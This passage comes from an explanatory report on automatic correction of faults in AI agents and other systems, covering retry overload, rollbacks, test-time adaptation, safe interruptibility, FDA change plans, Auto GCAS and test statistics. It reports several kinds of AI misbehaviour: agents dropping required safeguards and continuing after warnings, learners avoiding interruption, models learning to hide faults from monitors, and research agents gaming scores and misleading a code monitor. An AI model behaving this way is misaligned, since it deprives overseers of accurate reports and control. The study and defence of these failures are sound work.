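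Although none of this automation was an AI system, a retailer whose AI agent has a monitor, a restart script and an automatic fallback has a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. Each part can respond to another part's action as if it were a new fault.

### Overload that continues after its cause has gone

AWS restored the DNS records in about two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted until 2:20 the next afternoon, almost twelve hours longer. This was partly due to what AWS calls "congestive collapse". The software that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one, a time-limited record that has to be renewed. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was unavailable. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

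Retries can have the same effect on a much smaller system. Suppose the refund agent looks up seven orders a minute in a database that can answer 20 a minute. If it gets no answer within a minute, it tries again, up to three more times. While the database is down, each order leads to four lookups, or 28 a minute, which is still too many when the database recovers. If the database also processes lookups the agent has given up on, the queue grows until every lookup waits longer than a minute. The agent then repeats all of them, and the load stays at 28 a minute.

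With demand d, capacity c and up to k retries, an overload can keep itself going when

d < c < d × (1 + k)

The database can handle normal demand, but not the added retries. Limiting the agent to one retry would reduce the load to 14 lookups a minute, and the queue would clear. Otherwise, the retailer would have to hold back enough requests that fewer than five new orders a minute reached the database.

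An earlier outage, on 20 September 2015, shows how hard it can be to intervene. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, a brief network fault led many storage servers to request the same kind of information at once. Servers that got no answer in time stopped serving customers and retried, and the extra load made healthy servers fail too. Within 18 minutes, the error rate was approaching 55 percent. Engineers couldn't add capacity because the overloaded service couldn't accept their commands. They first had to pause its incoming requests, which they did almost three hours after the fault. This is a good reason to give an AI agent's stop commands their own route, separate from the queue of ordinary requests.

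Restarts can relieve an overload or make it worse. In 2025, AWS limited incoming work and then restarted selected machines, which emptied their queues and let the renewals finish. Restarting everything without limiting the work could have sent all the requests back at once. A restarted AI agent may also have to process its whole conversation again. If a trigger restarts every agent that responds slowly, each restart gives the overloaded model more work, which slows the other agents and triggers more restarts.

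### Agents that drop a safeguard while recovering

When a tool fails, an AI agent may also correct its own course by retrying, using another tool or making a new plan, usually without anyone approving the change. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested whether agents keep the required safeguards when they do this. They gave seven language models 12 kinds of task involving file changes, uploads and database queries. Each task required a safeguard, such as a backup before changing a file or an access check before a query. The researchers ran the tasks without faults, with faults introduced at random, and with faults in the safeguard itself. They judged the runs by what had happened to the files and data, not by the agents' own accounts.

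| Condition | Completed runs counted | Protection lost for any reason | Protection lost after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added fault | 251 | 33.5% | – |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 3.6% |
| Faults in the safeguard | 249 | 49.4% | 16.5% |

When the safeguard failed, agents weakened security while recovering in about one in six runs. But they also skipped protection in a third of the runs with no added fault. Counting only the protections lost after a fault can miss this second problem. GPT-4.1 mini had no such losses, but it had left out the protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with a failing safeguard, while DeepSeek Flash kept it in all 36.

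The agent still finished its task in 39 of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault. An operator who measured recovery by completed tasks would have counted those 39 runs as successes.

Telling the agent about the failure more clearly did not reliably help. In a second experiment with four of the models, 68 runs continued without protection even after a trustworthy check had reported that it was missing. Repeated failures made DeepSeek V4 Pro lose protection more often, from 7 of 36 runs with one injected failure to 20 of 36 with up to three. Qwen Plus showed no such trend.

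A check outside the agent worked much better. Ma and colleagues built a system called ARGUS, which verifies the required protection immediately before each sensitive operation, whatever plan the agent is following. They recorded 97 losses of protection without these checks and none in 576 scheduled runs with them. They point out that correctly built checks should produce this result in a test, and that it is little evidence about operations in a live system that don't pass through the checks.

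Blocking alone left many tasks unfinished. With a failing safeguard, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when the gate only refused unsafe steps, but 21 of 33 when ARGUS also guided it towards a permitted alternative. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, while other models gained less. The gate also has to use current information. In a scripted test, a version that relied on earlier approvals failed in the same way as the delayed Enactor at AWS, letting through all 112 operations whose approval was no longer valid. A version that rechecked approvals rejected all of them.

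Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones, though the design should carry over more easily. If the refund agent has to compare each return with the warehouse's records, the payment service can refuse any refund without a current record. When the warehouse system is down, those refunds should go to staff so that the agent has a permitted way to finish its work.

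### Harm that appears later

A rollback can restore a weakness that had already been fixed. Suppose some customers discover how to get a retailer's refund agent to pay twice, and the retailer fixes this on Tuesday. On Friday the agent starts quoting the wrong delivery dates, so software automatically restores last week's version. This corrects the dates but allows double refunds again, and the retailer may lose more than before if more customers now know the trick. The retailer could put such fixes in the payment service, where a rollback of the agent wouldn't remove them. It could also prevent the software from restoring versions with known weaknesses, although that may leave no recent version to restore.

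Restarts can hide a recurring fault. Suppose the refund agent begins to misread orders after about six hours of continuous work, and a trigger restarts it ten minutes later. Each restart takes a minute, so the agent is available 99.7 percent of the time and the dashboard looks fine. But the agent mishandles about 70 requests before each restart, or roughly 280 a day over four restarts. If the volume of work causes the fault, it will occur more often in a busy season. Counting the restarts and calling a person when the count rises would expose the problem. A restart also doesn't fix a cause outside the agent. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns that the cause can be hidden in external data that an AI system consults, in which case similar incidents may recur.

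Clean-up can destroy evidence of what caused the problem. If the software terminates a run and deletes its working files, the specialist may have only the flag left. Running the same request again may not help, since a language model can respond differently and the outside data may have changed. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that an AI system's abnormal behaviour is difficult to reproduce after an incident. Exponent could time events in the Cruise accident to a hundredth of a second because the car had kept its sensor and camera records. NASA received nothing after the orbiter's last transmission, and its board could only give the likely causes. The refund software should therefore save the transcript, the agent's version and the data it consulted before deleting anything. This takes storage space and keeps customers' details for longer, so the retailer needs a rule for when to delete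 the copies.

### Suspending too much

The Japan AI Safety Institute names "excessive system-wide suspension" as a risk when nobody knows how far a fault extends. In one of its examples, a database that an AI system consults mistakenly contains personal information. If the operator can't identify and isolate the affected files, it may have to shut down the whole system. The institute recommends containing a fault in the smallest possible unit, for example by disconnecting one outside service or switching one model.

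Suppose the refund agent misreads only orders from one warehouse, which account for 5 percent of requests. Pausing the whole agent for a day costs about $48,000, compared with $2,400 for pausing those orders alone. If it takes two hours to find out which orders are affected, the retailer can pause everything until then and keep only the affected orders paused for the rest of the day, at a total cost of about $6,200. This requires software that can separate orders by warehouse.

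The harm is greater where other services rely on the same model. If that model also answers delivery questions and checks for fraud, suspending it stops those services too. In the AWS outage, a failure that began with one database's address records spread to Amazon Connect, which companies use to run call centres, and some callers heard busy tones or silence.

A suspension that is too narrow can also do harm, and the Japan AI Safety Institute warns against underestimating the scope as well. Every driverless Cruise car ran software with the same defect, so if Cruise had paused only the car in the accident, the others could have had the same kind of accident. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet on 26 October, more than three weeks after the accident and two days after California suspended its permit. The scope of a suspension should match the suspected cause, which may be a single file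 or software that hundreds of machines share.

### Limits on automatic correction

After the 2025 outage, AWS began adding "velocity control", a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Suppose a service runs at three sites, each at 60 percent of its capacity. If the load balancer removes one site, the other two run at 90 percent, but if it removes two, the last would have to run at 180 percent. Limiting removal to one site prevents the load balancer from causing that overload. But if two sites really have failed, it keeps sending customers to a broken one until a person intervenes.

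The main objection to such limits is that they delay justified corrections, as in that example. For the refund agent, the software could first pause only a tenth of the runs, compare them with the warehouse's records for two minutes, and then pause the rest if the records confirm the fault. If the flag is right, waiting costs 0.9 × 2 × $200 = $360. If it is wrong, the retailer saves nine-tenths of the $1,000 cost of a full pause, or $900. Assuming the records reliably show whether the flag is right, the staged pause is cheaper whenever the flag has less than about a 71 percent chance of being right. It is therefore clearly worthwhile at the original monitor's precision of 15 percent, but at 91 percent it is better to pause everything immediately.

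Allowing only one corrective action at a time would keep the software from rolling back the agent while another program is switching to the fallback. It would also make the result easier to interpret, since two simultaneous changes leave staff unsure which one helped. The usual method is a lock, which one program holds while it works, but if that program hangs, it blocks every other correction. Engineers can make the lock expire, but the hung program may later resume and act on old information, as the Enactor did. Each program should therefore have to confirm that it still holds the lock before each change.

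The software also needs to check that its action helped, preferably by measuring the original harm. For refunds, this means counting wrong payments rather than flags. The check takes time because a short period without wrong payments may be due to chance. If wrong payments occur at random, once a minute on average, there is a 5 percent chance of seeing none for three minutes while the fault continues. If the action did not work, a three-minute check allows about $600 in further wrong payments.

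After one or two failed attempts, the software should stop and call a person. Alerting that person at the first attempt is usually better, because they can study the case while the software works. They also need a procedure to follow. AWS's engineers had none for the failed lease renewals, so they tried several measures and did not reach the one that worked until nearly two hours after the database had recovered.

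Much of this delay can come after an initial stop. The Cruise car had already stopped when its software moved it, and waiting there a few more seconds would have blocked a lane. Stopping first doesn't work where waiting is dangerous. Mars Global Surveyor was losing power while it waited, so a slower response would have needed an orientation that kept its batteries cool and charged.

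## Corrections that change the model itself

The refund agent's model is unchanged after the software lifts a pause or restores a permission. Retraining and editing change the model's weights (its learned numbers), and the change outlasts the incident. An automatically written standing rule, which applies to every later run, also lasts, but people can read and delete it. Rollback also replaces the weights, but with a version the operator has already seen in use.

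### Why a changed model is hard to check

To check a pause, the specialist only has to confirm that the run stopped and the payment didn't go out. If the retailer instead retrains the agent to stop it paying twice, she can test for double payments, but the same weights also handle late returns, damaged goods and angry customers. The training may have affected any of these. For example, the agent may now be less likely to make payments that customers are owed.

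A side effect can be hard to find even when someone is looking for it. If retraining raised the share of harmful runs from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the retailer would have to examine about 23,500 runs from each version, and judge each one correctly, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 percent significance level. More tests wouldn't help if the fault affected only gift returns and the test set contained none. Other effects may not appear until the holidays, when customers ask for different things. By then the retailer may have trained newer versions on the agent's output, and restoring the old weights wouldn't correct the newer versions.

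A change to the model is seldom urgent, though. Pausing the system can hold off the harm while people examine the proposed repair, so the need to act quickly does little to justify skipping their review. The main exception is a system whose environment changes faster than people can retrain it.

### Models that learn from incoming data

An automatic retraining pipeline usually starts when accuracy falls or the incoming data change. It trains a new version on recent examples and deploys it if it scores better than the old one. The result depends on who or what labelled the examples. Suppose the retailer retrains its monitor every week on the specialist's decisions. She sees only flagged runs, so the one harmful run in ten that the monitor misses enters the training data as harmless. The new monitor learns to classify similar runs as harmless, and a test on data labelled the same way shows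 no decline in accuracy. Labels from a random sample of unflagged runs would reduce this problem.

Test-time adaptation goes further and updates a model on each batch of inputs as it arrives, without any labels. It is mainly a technique for image recognition, where a camera may meet fog or dust that was missing from the training pictures. One influential method, Tent, adjusts a small part of the model to make its predictions more confident. It does this by reducing their entropy,

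H = −Σ p × log p

where the sum runs over the probabilities p that the model gives to the possible labels. H is zero when the model puts all its probability on one label. But a confident model can still be wrong, and one that labels every picture "dog" with complete certainty also has zero entropy.

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested such methods over long runs. They distorted photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, so that one kind of damage gradually gave way to another. Each run had 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual benchmark. They did 27 runs at three levels of difficulty, and called a method "collapsed" if its accuracy fell below that of the same model without adaptation. The table gives average accuracy on the older benchmark and on the new one at medium difficulty, where the two are roughly comparable.

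| Method | Shorter benchmark | Long runs, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb (periodic reset) | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA more than doubled the unadapted model's accuracy on the shorter benchmark but was almost useless on the longer one. Anyone who tested it only on the shorter benchmark would have had good reason to deploy it. EATA, which adds a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values, performed much better. With a different type of network, though, EATA was also less accurate than the unadapted model, at 38.5 percent against 42.0 percent.

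RDumb adapts in much the same way as ETA but restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. These resets raised accuracy from 1.1 to 38.9 percent. They limit how long errors can build on each other but don't detect or diagnose them. Resetting works because the original model is a known state that is always available.

Resetting also discards anything useful the model has learned. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports significant drops in accuracy right after each reset, and argues that one fixed interval is unlikely to suit every case. It still finds the problem in long runs with other kinds of image change and with newer methods that should in theory avoid it. The paper's own alternative has no interval to tune and, by its developers' assessment, performs about as well as RDumb. An operator could also keep an unadapted copy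 running and reset the adapted model whenever it does worse than the copy, but comparing the two requires labels, and test-time adaptation exists largely because labels are missing.

### Learning from interruptions

If a model keeps learning while software interrupts it, the interruptions can affect what it learns. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside, which is more important and earns more reward. When it rains, which is half the time, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside. The robot may learn that going outside earns little reward and stay indoors, which nobody intended. A robot can also learn to seek interruptions, for example if being carried saves it a slow journey.

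In their account, an interruption temporarily replaces the learner's choice of action with the operator's. Roughly, a learner is safely interruptible if the policy it would follow if left alone still converges on the one that would be best without any interruptions, even as the operator raises the chance that an interruption takes effect towards 100 percent over time. This must hold whatever rule decides when to interrupt and what to do instead. The chance has to rise slowly enough for the learner to keep finding out what happens when it isn't interrupted.

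Whether a learner meets the definition can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods of reinforcement learning, both estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually taken next

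Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose γ is 1 and the robot earns 10 points for sorting indoors, 15 for carrying in a box, and none for going outside or being carried inside. Sarsa averages over what happened, including the interruptions, so it values going outside at 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 0 = 7.5 points and keeps the robot indoors. Q-learning uses the best available next action even if the person prevented it, so it values going outside at 15. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under suitable conditions and that standard Sarsa isn't. They also fixed Sarsa by having it use the action the learner would have chosen itself.

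The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each visited infinitely often. Neither condition is realistic for a language model, which rarely sees the same conversation twice. The proof also describes only the eventual result of learning, so a robot could avoid interruptions for a long time before reaching it. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to language models through policy-gradient methods, which make the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. These methods learn from what actually happened, so in this respect they are closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning. A language model can also read about shutdown in its training text or instructions, and might try to avoid it without ever having been interrupted.

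How to score an interrupted run still matters in practice. If the retailer trains its agent on past runs and scores each paused run as zero, the agent learns to avoid whatever tends to come before a pause. That could be a wrongful payment, but it could also be a legitimate refund for three items.

### Training-safe recovery

Training a model on a monitor's verdicts can teach it to hide a fault instead of correcting it. On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded to this danger by publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices are intended for organisations that train and evaluate such agents, particularly before release.

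One practice is "training-safe recovery". According to The National Law Review, an organisation's recovery from an incident during training should neither reinforce the patterns of activity that led to the incident nor make later adverse activity harder to detect.

Suppose an agent in training scores well by getting help from an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. If staff stop training and restart from the latest checkpoint, that checkpoint may already include what the model learned from that success. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the first such episode, and leaving out the affected episodes, would meet the first requirement. Subtracting points for every flagged episode would probably violate the second, because episodes the monitor misses keep their full score.

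Leaving out only the flagged runs is better, but it has a similar weakness. A monitor that catches 90 percent of these episodes leaves the 10 percent it can't detect in the training data. Closing the network gap is more reliable because it doesn't require judging each run. Staff could also keep a second monitor out of training and use it only to check the result. Otherwise, they might see fewer flags after the recovery and have no way to tell whether the model behaves better or has become harder to monitor.

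### Automated researchers that repair models

AI agents can now design such training. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce safety failures with minimal human involvement. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The agent reduced the rate of failures such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

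*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger test on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, invented facts, privacy violations and obeying instructions hidden in data. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor then checked the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model. The agents couldn't use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

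The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap closed between the original model and a perfect result:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The program combined scores on three to five benchmarks by their geometric mean, which drops to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closes 90, 90 and 10 percent of the gaps on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 63 percent but a geometric mean of 43 percent. Scoring this way discourages repairs that work on one test and fail on another. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

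Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all tests that used Petri, an auditing tool, to try to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

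Chen and colleagues checked for side effects more narrowly, testing only general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method only if the 95 percent confidence interval of the new score lay entirely below that of the old one. On a test of 500 questions where the original model got 60 percent right, a method could lower the score by 8 points and still pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a method could also have damaged abilities they did not test. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

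For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method, which agents found after an average of 6.4 hours, beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Some of the agents' advantage comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores. The geometric mean also puts first attempts at a disadvantage, because a single benchmark without improvement reduces the whole score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that people refine the methods that agents find.

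Another monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. None of the 39 became a reported result. The cheating monitor used the same model as the agents, so it may share their blind spots, and the true rate could be higher.

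In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues note that reducing one failure can worsen another, so they had the agent treat all ten together. They rejected any method that made one of the ten significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware of being tested. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The scores came from Petri, which the agent had been optimising against, so they probably overstate how well the repair worked.

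The study tests proposed repairs to models in a laboratory, not unreviewed changes to a deployed model. People chose the failures, validated the benchmarks and could inspect every method before anyone used it. If an operator let such agents repair a live service unsupervised, a repair that passed every test could still be wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that, even without sabotage, automated alignment research can produce compelling results with critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. The paper is mainly about work that is hard to supervise, whereas Chen and colleagues chose their task partly because they could evaluate it with benchmarks. But an unfamiliar fault in a deployed agent usually has no benchmark yet.

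### Rules that an agent writes for itself

A standing rule changes an agent's behaviour without retraining. In AIR, the system by Xiao and colleagues, agents write guardrail rules after an incident. These rules apply to an agent's plans, so they can block an action before it happens. After the incident with the copied file, for example, the agent wrote a rule against plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders.

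Xiao and colleagues ran the same tasks three times, keeping and refining the rules between rounds. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 on 100 tasks for the code agent, from 67 to 5 to 2 on 100 tasks for the household agent, and from 8 to 1 to 0 on 50 tasks for the browser agent. The agents needed only 9, 11 and 6 rules, respectively. Because the tasks were the same each time, the results are stronger evidence that the rules prevent repeat incidents than that they prevent new ones. Xiao and colleagues also did not separately measure how often the rules blocked harmless plans, which matters because a rule against every plan would also have prevented all the incidents.

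Nor did they compare these guardrail rules with ones that developers had written. They did make that comparison for AIR's other kind of rule, which tells the agent how to recognise and repair an incident. GPT-5 wrote a set of these from three hand-written examples and some sample tasks, and nobody corrected them:

| Agent | Detected with developers' rules | Detected with GPT-5's rules | Repaired with developers' rules | Repaired with GPT-5's rules |
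|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96% | 85% | – | – |
| Simulated household | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% |
| Web browser | 94% | 89% | 98% | 85% |

The repair figures are shares of the detected incidents. GPT-5's rules were somewhat worse on every measure. Some were too specific, such as a rule about a metal fork in a microwave that missed other dangerous objects. Others were so general that they could cause false alarms, and some prescribed impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to validate and correct automatically written rules.

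There is usually time for the specialist to read a guardrail rule before it takes effect, because the agent has already dealt with the incident when it writes the rule. If the same incident would recur once an hour and cost the retailer $200 each time, waiting half an hour for the specialist would cost about $100. A bad rule that turned away 1 percent of customers for a week would cost about $3,500, at $5 per request. By the formula for acting at once, the rule should take effect without review only if it has more than a 97 percent chance of being right.

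Automatic rules are also open to abuse. A customer who provokes an incident involving gift cards might cause the agent to write a rule against refunds to gift cards for all customers. That rule would stay in place until someone noticed it, whereas a pause provoked the same way would end within the hour. If a rule has to take effect immediately, the retailer can at least give it an expiry date.

### Permission in advance

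Medical device regulators can approve some changes in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that improves with each new batch of data. In 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

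The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024), recommends that a change control plan have three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and states whether people or software will make them. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with acceptance criteria set in advance. The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the protocol controls those risks, how the changes affect each other, and their combined effect.

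For software that looks for tumours in X-rays, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners. The new version might have to find at least 95 percent of the tumours in a test set that the developers never used for training. It could not start diagnosing fractures, because changes have to stay within the device's intended use. An engineer who writes a trigger for the refund agent also approves a class of actions in advance, but the FDA's plan adds an outside reviewer and a test that every change must pass.

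The requirement to consider how changes add up matters for automatic retraining. If each new version may be up to one point worse than the last, ten updates can all pass and together leave the model ten points worse than the original. Also comparing each version with the original would prevent this.

The retailer could write a plan of this kind for the refund agent. It might allow weekly retraining on returns of several items, forbid any change to the payment limit, and require that wrong payments not increase on a fixed set of test orders. The requests vary, but the task is narrow enough for someone to list most of what could go wrong.

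Covering a general-purpose model with one plan seems much harder. The FDA starts from an intended use, but a model that writes software, gives advice and controls other programs has no comparable boundary. An impact assessment would have to predict effects on tasks the developer has never seen. Chen and colleagues defined each failure precisely and set the tests beforehand, which is close to the first two parts of a plan, yet they couldn't rule out damage to abilities they hadn't measured. General-purpose models also lack a regulator that reviews such plans as the FDA does for devices.

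A more workable approach would be to give each application its own plan and leave the shared model alone. The retailer could train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that only the refund agent loads. A faulty adapter could affect refunds but not the delivery or fraud services that use the same model, and the retailer could remove it without changing those services. This approach wouldn't help with a fault in the shared model, such as a general tendency to deceive users. Repairing that fault would change every application's behaviour at once, and each application would need its own tests before the repaired model went into service.

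## How trust in automatic correction is established

The trustworthiness of a correction mechanism depends on how often it acts when it should, how often it acts when it shouldn't, and what state it leaves behind. Trust is people's willingness to rely on the mechanism, and it can be higher or lower than the mechanism warrants. For example, about 15 percent of the refund monitor's flags are correct, which is about nine a day. A specialist who confirms every pause without reading the case trusts the monitor too much, while one who dismisses every flag as noise trusts it too little.

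John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, in which people rely on automation for things it can't do, and too little leads to disuse, in which they ignore or switch off automation that would have helped. Lee and See also want people to trust each part of a system according to what that part can do. The specialist might reasonably rely on the monitor to detect repeated payments, which it can count, but hardly at all to detect that a customer has manipulated the agent.

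People's actions are an imperfect guide to what they trust. A specialist with forty cases waiting may confirm pauses she doubts, and those confirmations will look the same in the retailer's records as ones she is certain about.

### A system that takes over from fighter pilots

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard turn. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground.

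Before Auto GCAS, collision avoidance systems only warned the pilot. According to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, these warnings were prone to false alarms, an unconscious pilot couldn't respond to them, and a conscious one might misunderstand them or fly the wrong escape maneuver. But pilots disliked the idea of software taking the controls. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), an ASASI presentation for air-safety investigators, says that Auto GCAS met "fierce resistance" from pilots despite its potential to save their lives.

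The designers ranked three aims: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the first forbids any manoeuvre that would lose control of the aircraft or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. The second requires the system to stay in the background during low flying, combat manoeuvres and close formation. Because avoiding the collision came last, the designers accepted that the system would not prevent every crash. They aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of crash that had happened before.

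Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain and, to avoid impeding pilots, starts the recovery "at the last instant", in AFRL's words. To find out how late that should be, the engineers asked pilots to fly towards terrain under various conditions and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Lyons and colleagues call the result a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots stop regarding a recovery as a nuisance and the last moment at which the aircraft can still clear the ground.

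Earlier systems used height instead of the time left before impact. At a height of 500 metres, a jet diving at 200 metres per second is 2.5 seconds from the ground, while one descending at 20 metres per second has 25 seconds. A single height limit would either interrupt the slower pilot needlessly or rescue the faster one too late. Waiting until little time is left also raises precision, because a pilot who is flying low on purpose has usually pulled up by then.

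Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so it saves lives only if they leave it on. Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with it. Avoiding false alarms mattered most to them. They had also seen the system work in tests. Recoveries didn't take them by surprise, because two arrows on the display in front of them closed together as one approached. They had been trained to fly the same recovery themselves, a roll to level wings followed by a 5-G climb.

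These interviews explain trust better than calibration, because Lyons and colleagues didn't compare each pilot's trust with how well the system performed. Test pilots also know far more about the system than most users do. A later survey, *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors*, covered 142 operational F-16 pilots and found a medium-sized link between how easy to use and how useful they thought the system was, but it also measured acceptance rather than calibration. Lyons and colleagues also worry that pilots might fly more aggressively because they expect the system to save them. The arrows could make this easier by showing pilots how much room they have left.

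AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* gives the manufacturer's more recent count of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Neither count includes needless recoveries or crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they show that the system is valuable but not how often it errs. The individual saves are still fairly convincing. In one, a student fainted in a turn of more than 8 G and fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet. His instructor didn't know until they watched the cockpit recording whether the student or the software had pulled the aircraft up.

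Trust in Auto GCAS was possible because of three things that an AI agent's monitor usually lacks. First, Auto GCAS can measure the danger because the ground has a known position, whereas the refund monitor has to interpret a conversation. Second, Auto GCAS has one manoeuvre, which engineers have tested and pilots already know. The effects of pausing an agent can vary widely with what it was doing, as with the half-finished database migration. Third, Auto GCAS produces a visible result within seconds, while the retailer may never learn whether a customer whose request was paused was honest.

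Waiting until the last moment to act carries over to cases where that moment is known. If the payment service holds each refund for an hour, the software can leave a flagged refund to the specialist for 59 minutes and cancel it only if she hasn't decided by then.

### What error-free tests prove

According to Shapiro, Air Force testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a single failure. To find out how much such a record proves, suppose that a mechanism fails at a true rate r. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is

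(1 − r)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 0.5 percent, 100 trials would all succeed 61 percent of the time, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence that the rate is lower. The usual standard is 95 percent confidence. It requires enough trials that a mechanism with failure rate r would get through all of them at most 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 for n gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

To show that the refund monitor wrongly flags fewer than 0.5 percent of harmless runs, the retailer needs 598 harmless runs without a false flag. At 10,000 runs a day, that takes about an hour and a half. To show that the rate is below 0.01 percent, it needs 29,956 such runs, which take about three days. If the test allows one false flag, the 0.5 percent claim requires about 950 harmless runs.

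By this formula, 1,670 recoveries without a failure put the failure rate of Auto GCAS below 0.18 percent. But recoveries on the same flight share an aircraft, a pilot and the weather, so they may not be independent. If all the recoveries on a flight always succeeded or failed together, the testers had only 103 independent trials, one per flight, and the limit would be 2.9 percent.

Misses are harder to test for than false flags. Showing that the monitor misses fewer than 10 percent of harmful runs requires it to catch 29 of them in a row. The refund agent produces 29 harmful runs in three days, but somebody has to read all the unflagged runs to confirm that the monitor missed none. At five minutes each, 29,000 runs would take about 2,400 hours to read, more than a year's work for one person.

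The formula also assumes that future runs resemble the test runs. Suppose the retailer tests its monitor in October and shows that false flags affect fewer than 0.01 percent of harmless runs, or about one a day. In January it starts using a new courier for 5 percent of orders, and the courier's tracking messages make the monitor flag 4 percent of those runs. That adds 20 false flags a day. The October test was sound, but it included no orders from this courier. A customer looking for weaknesses breaks the assumption deliberately by sending kinds of requests the test left out.

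A new version of the agent or the monitor also breaks the assumption, and strictly speaking the count should then restart from zero. To show a rate below 0.001 percent, the retailer needs 299,572 clean runs, which takes 30 days. If it updates the agent every month, each version will be nearly due for replacement when its test ends. The retailer can argue that a small update leaves most of the old evidence valid, but it needs a basis for that other than the test itself.

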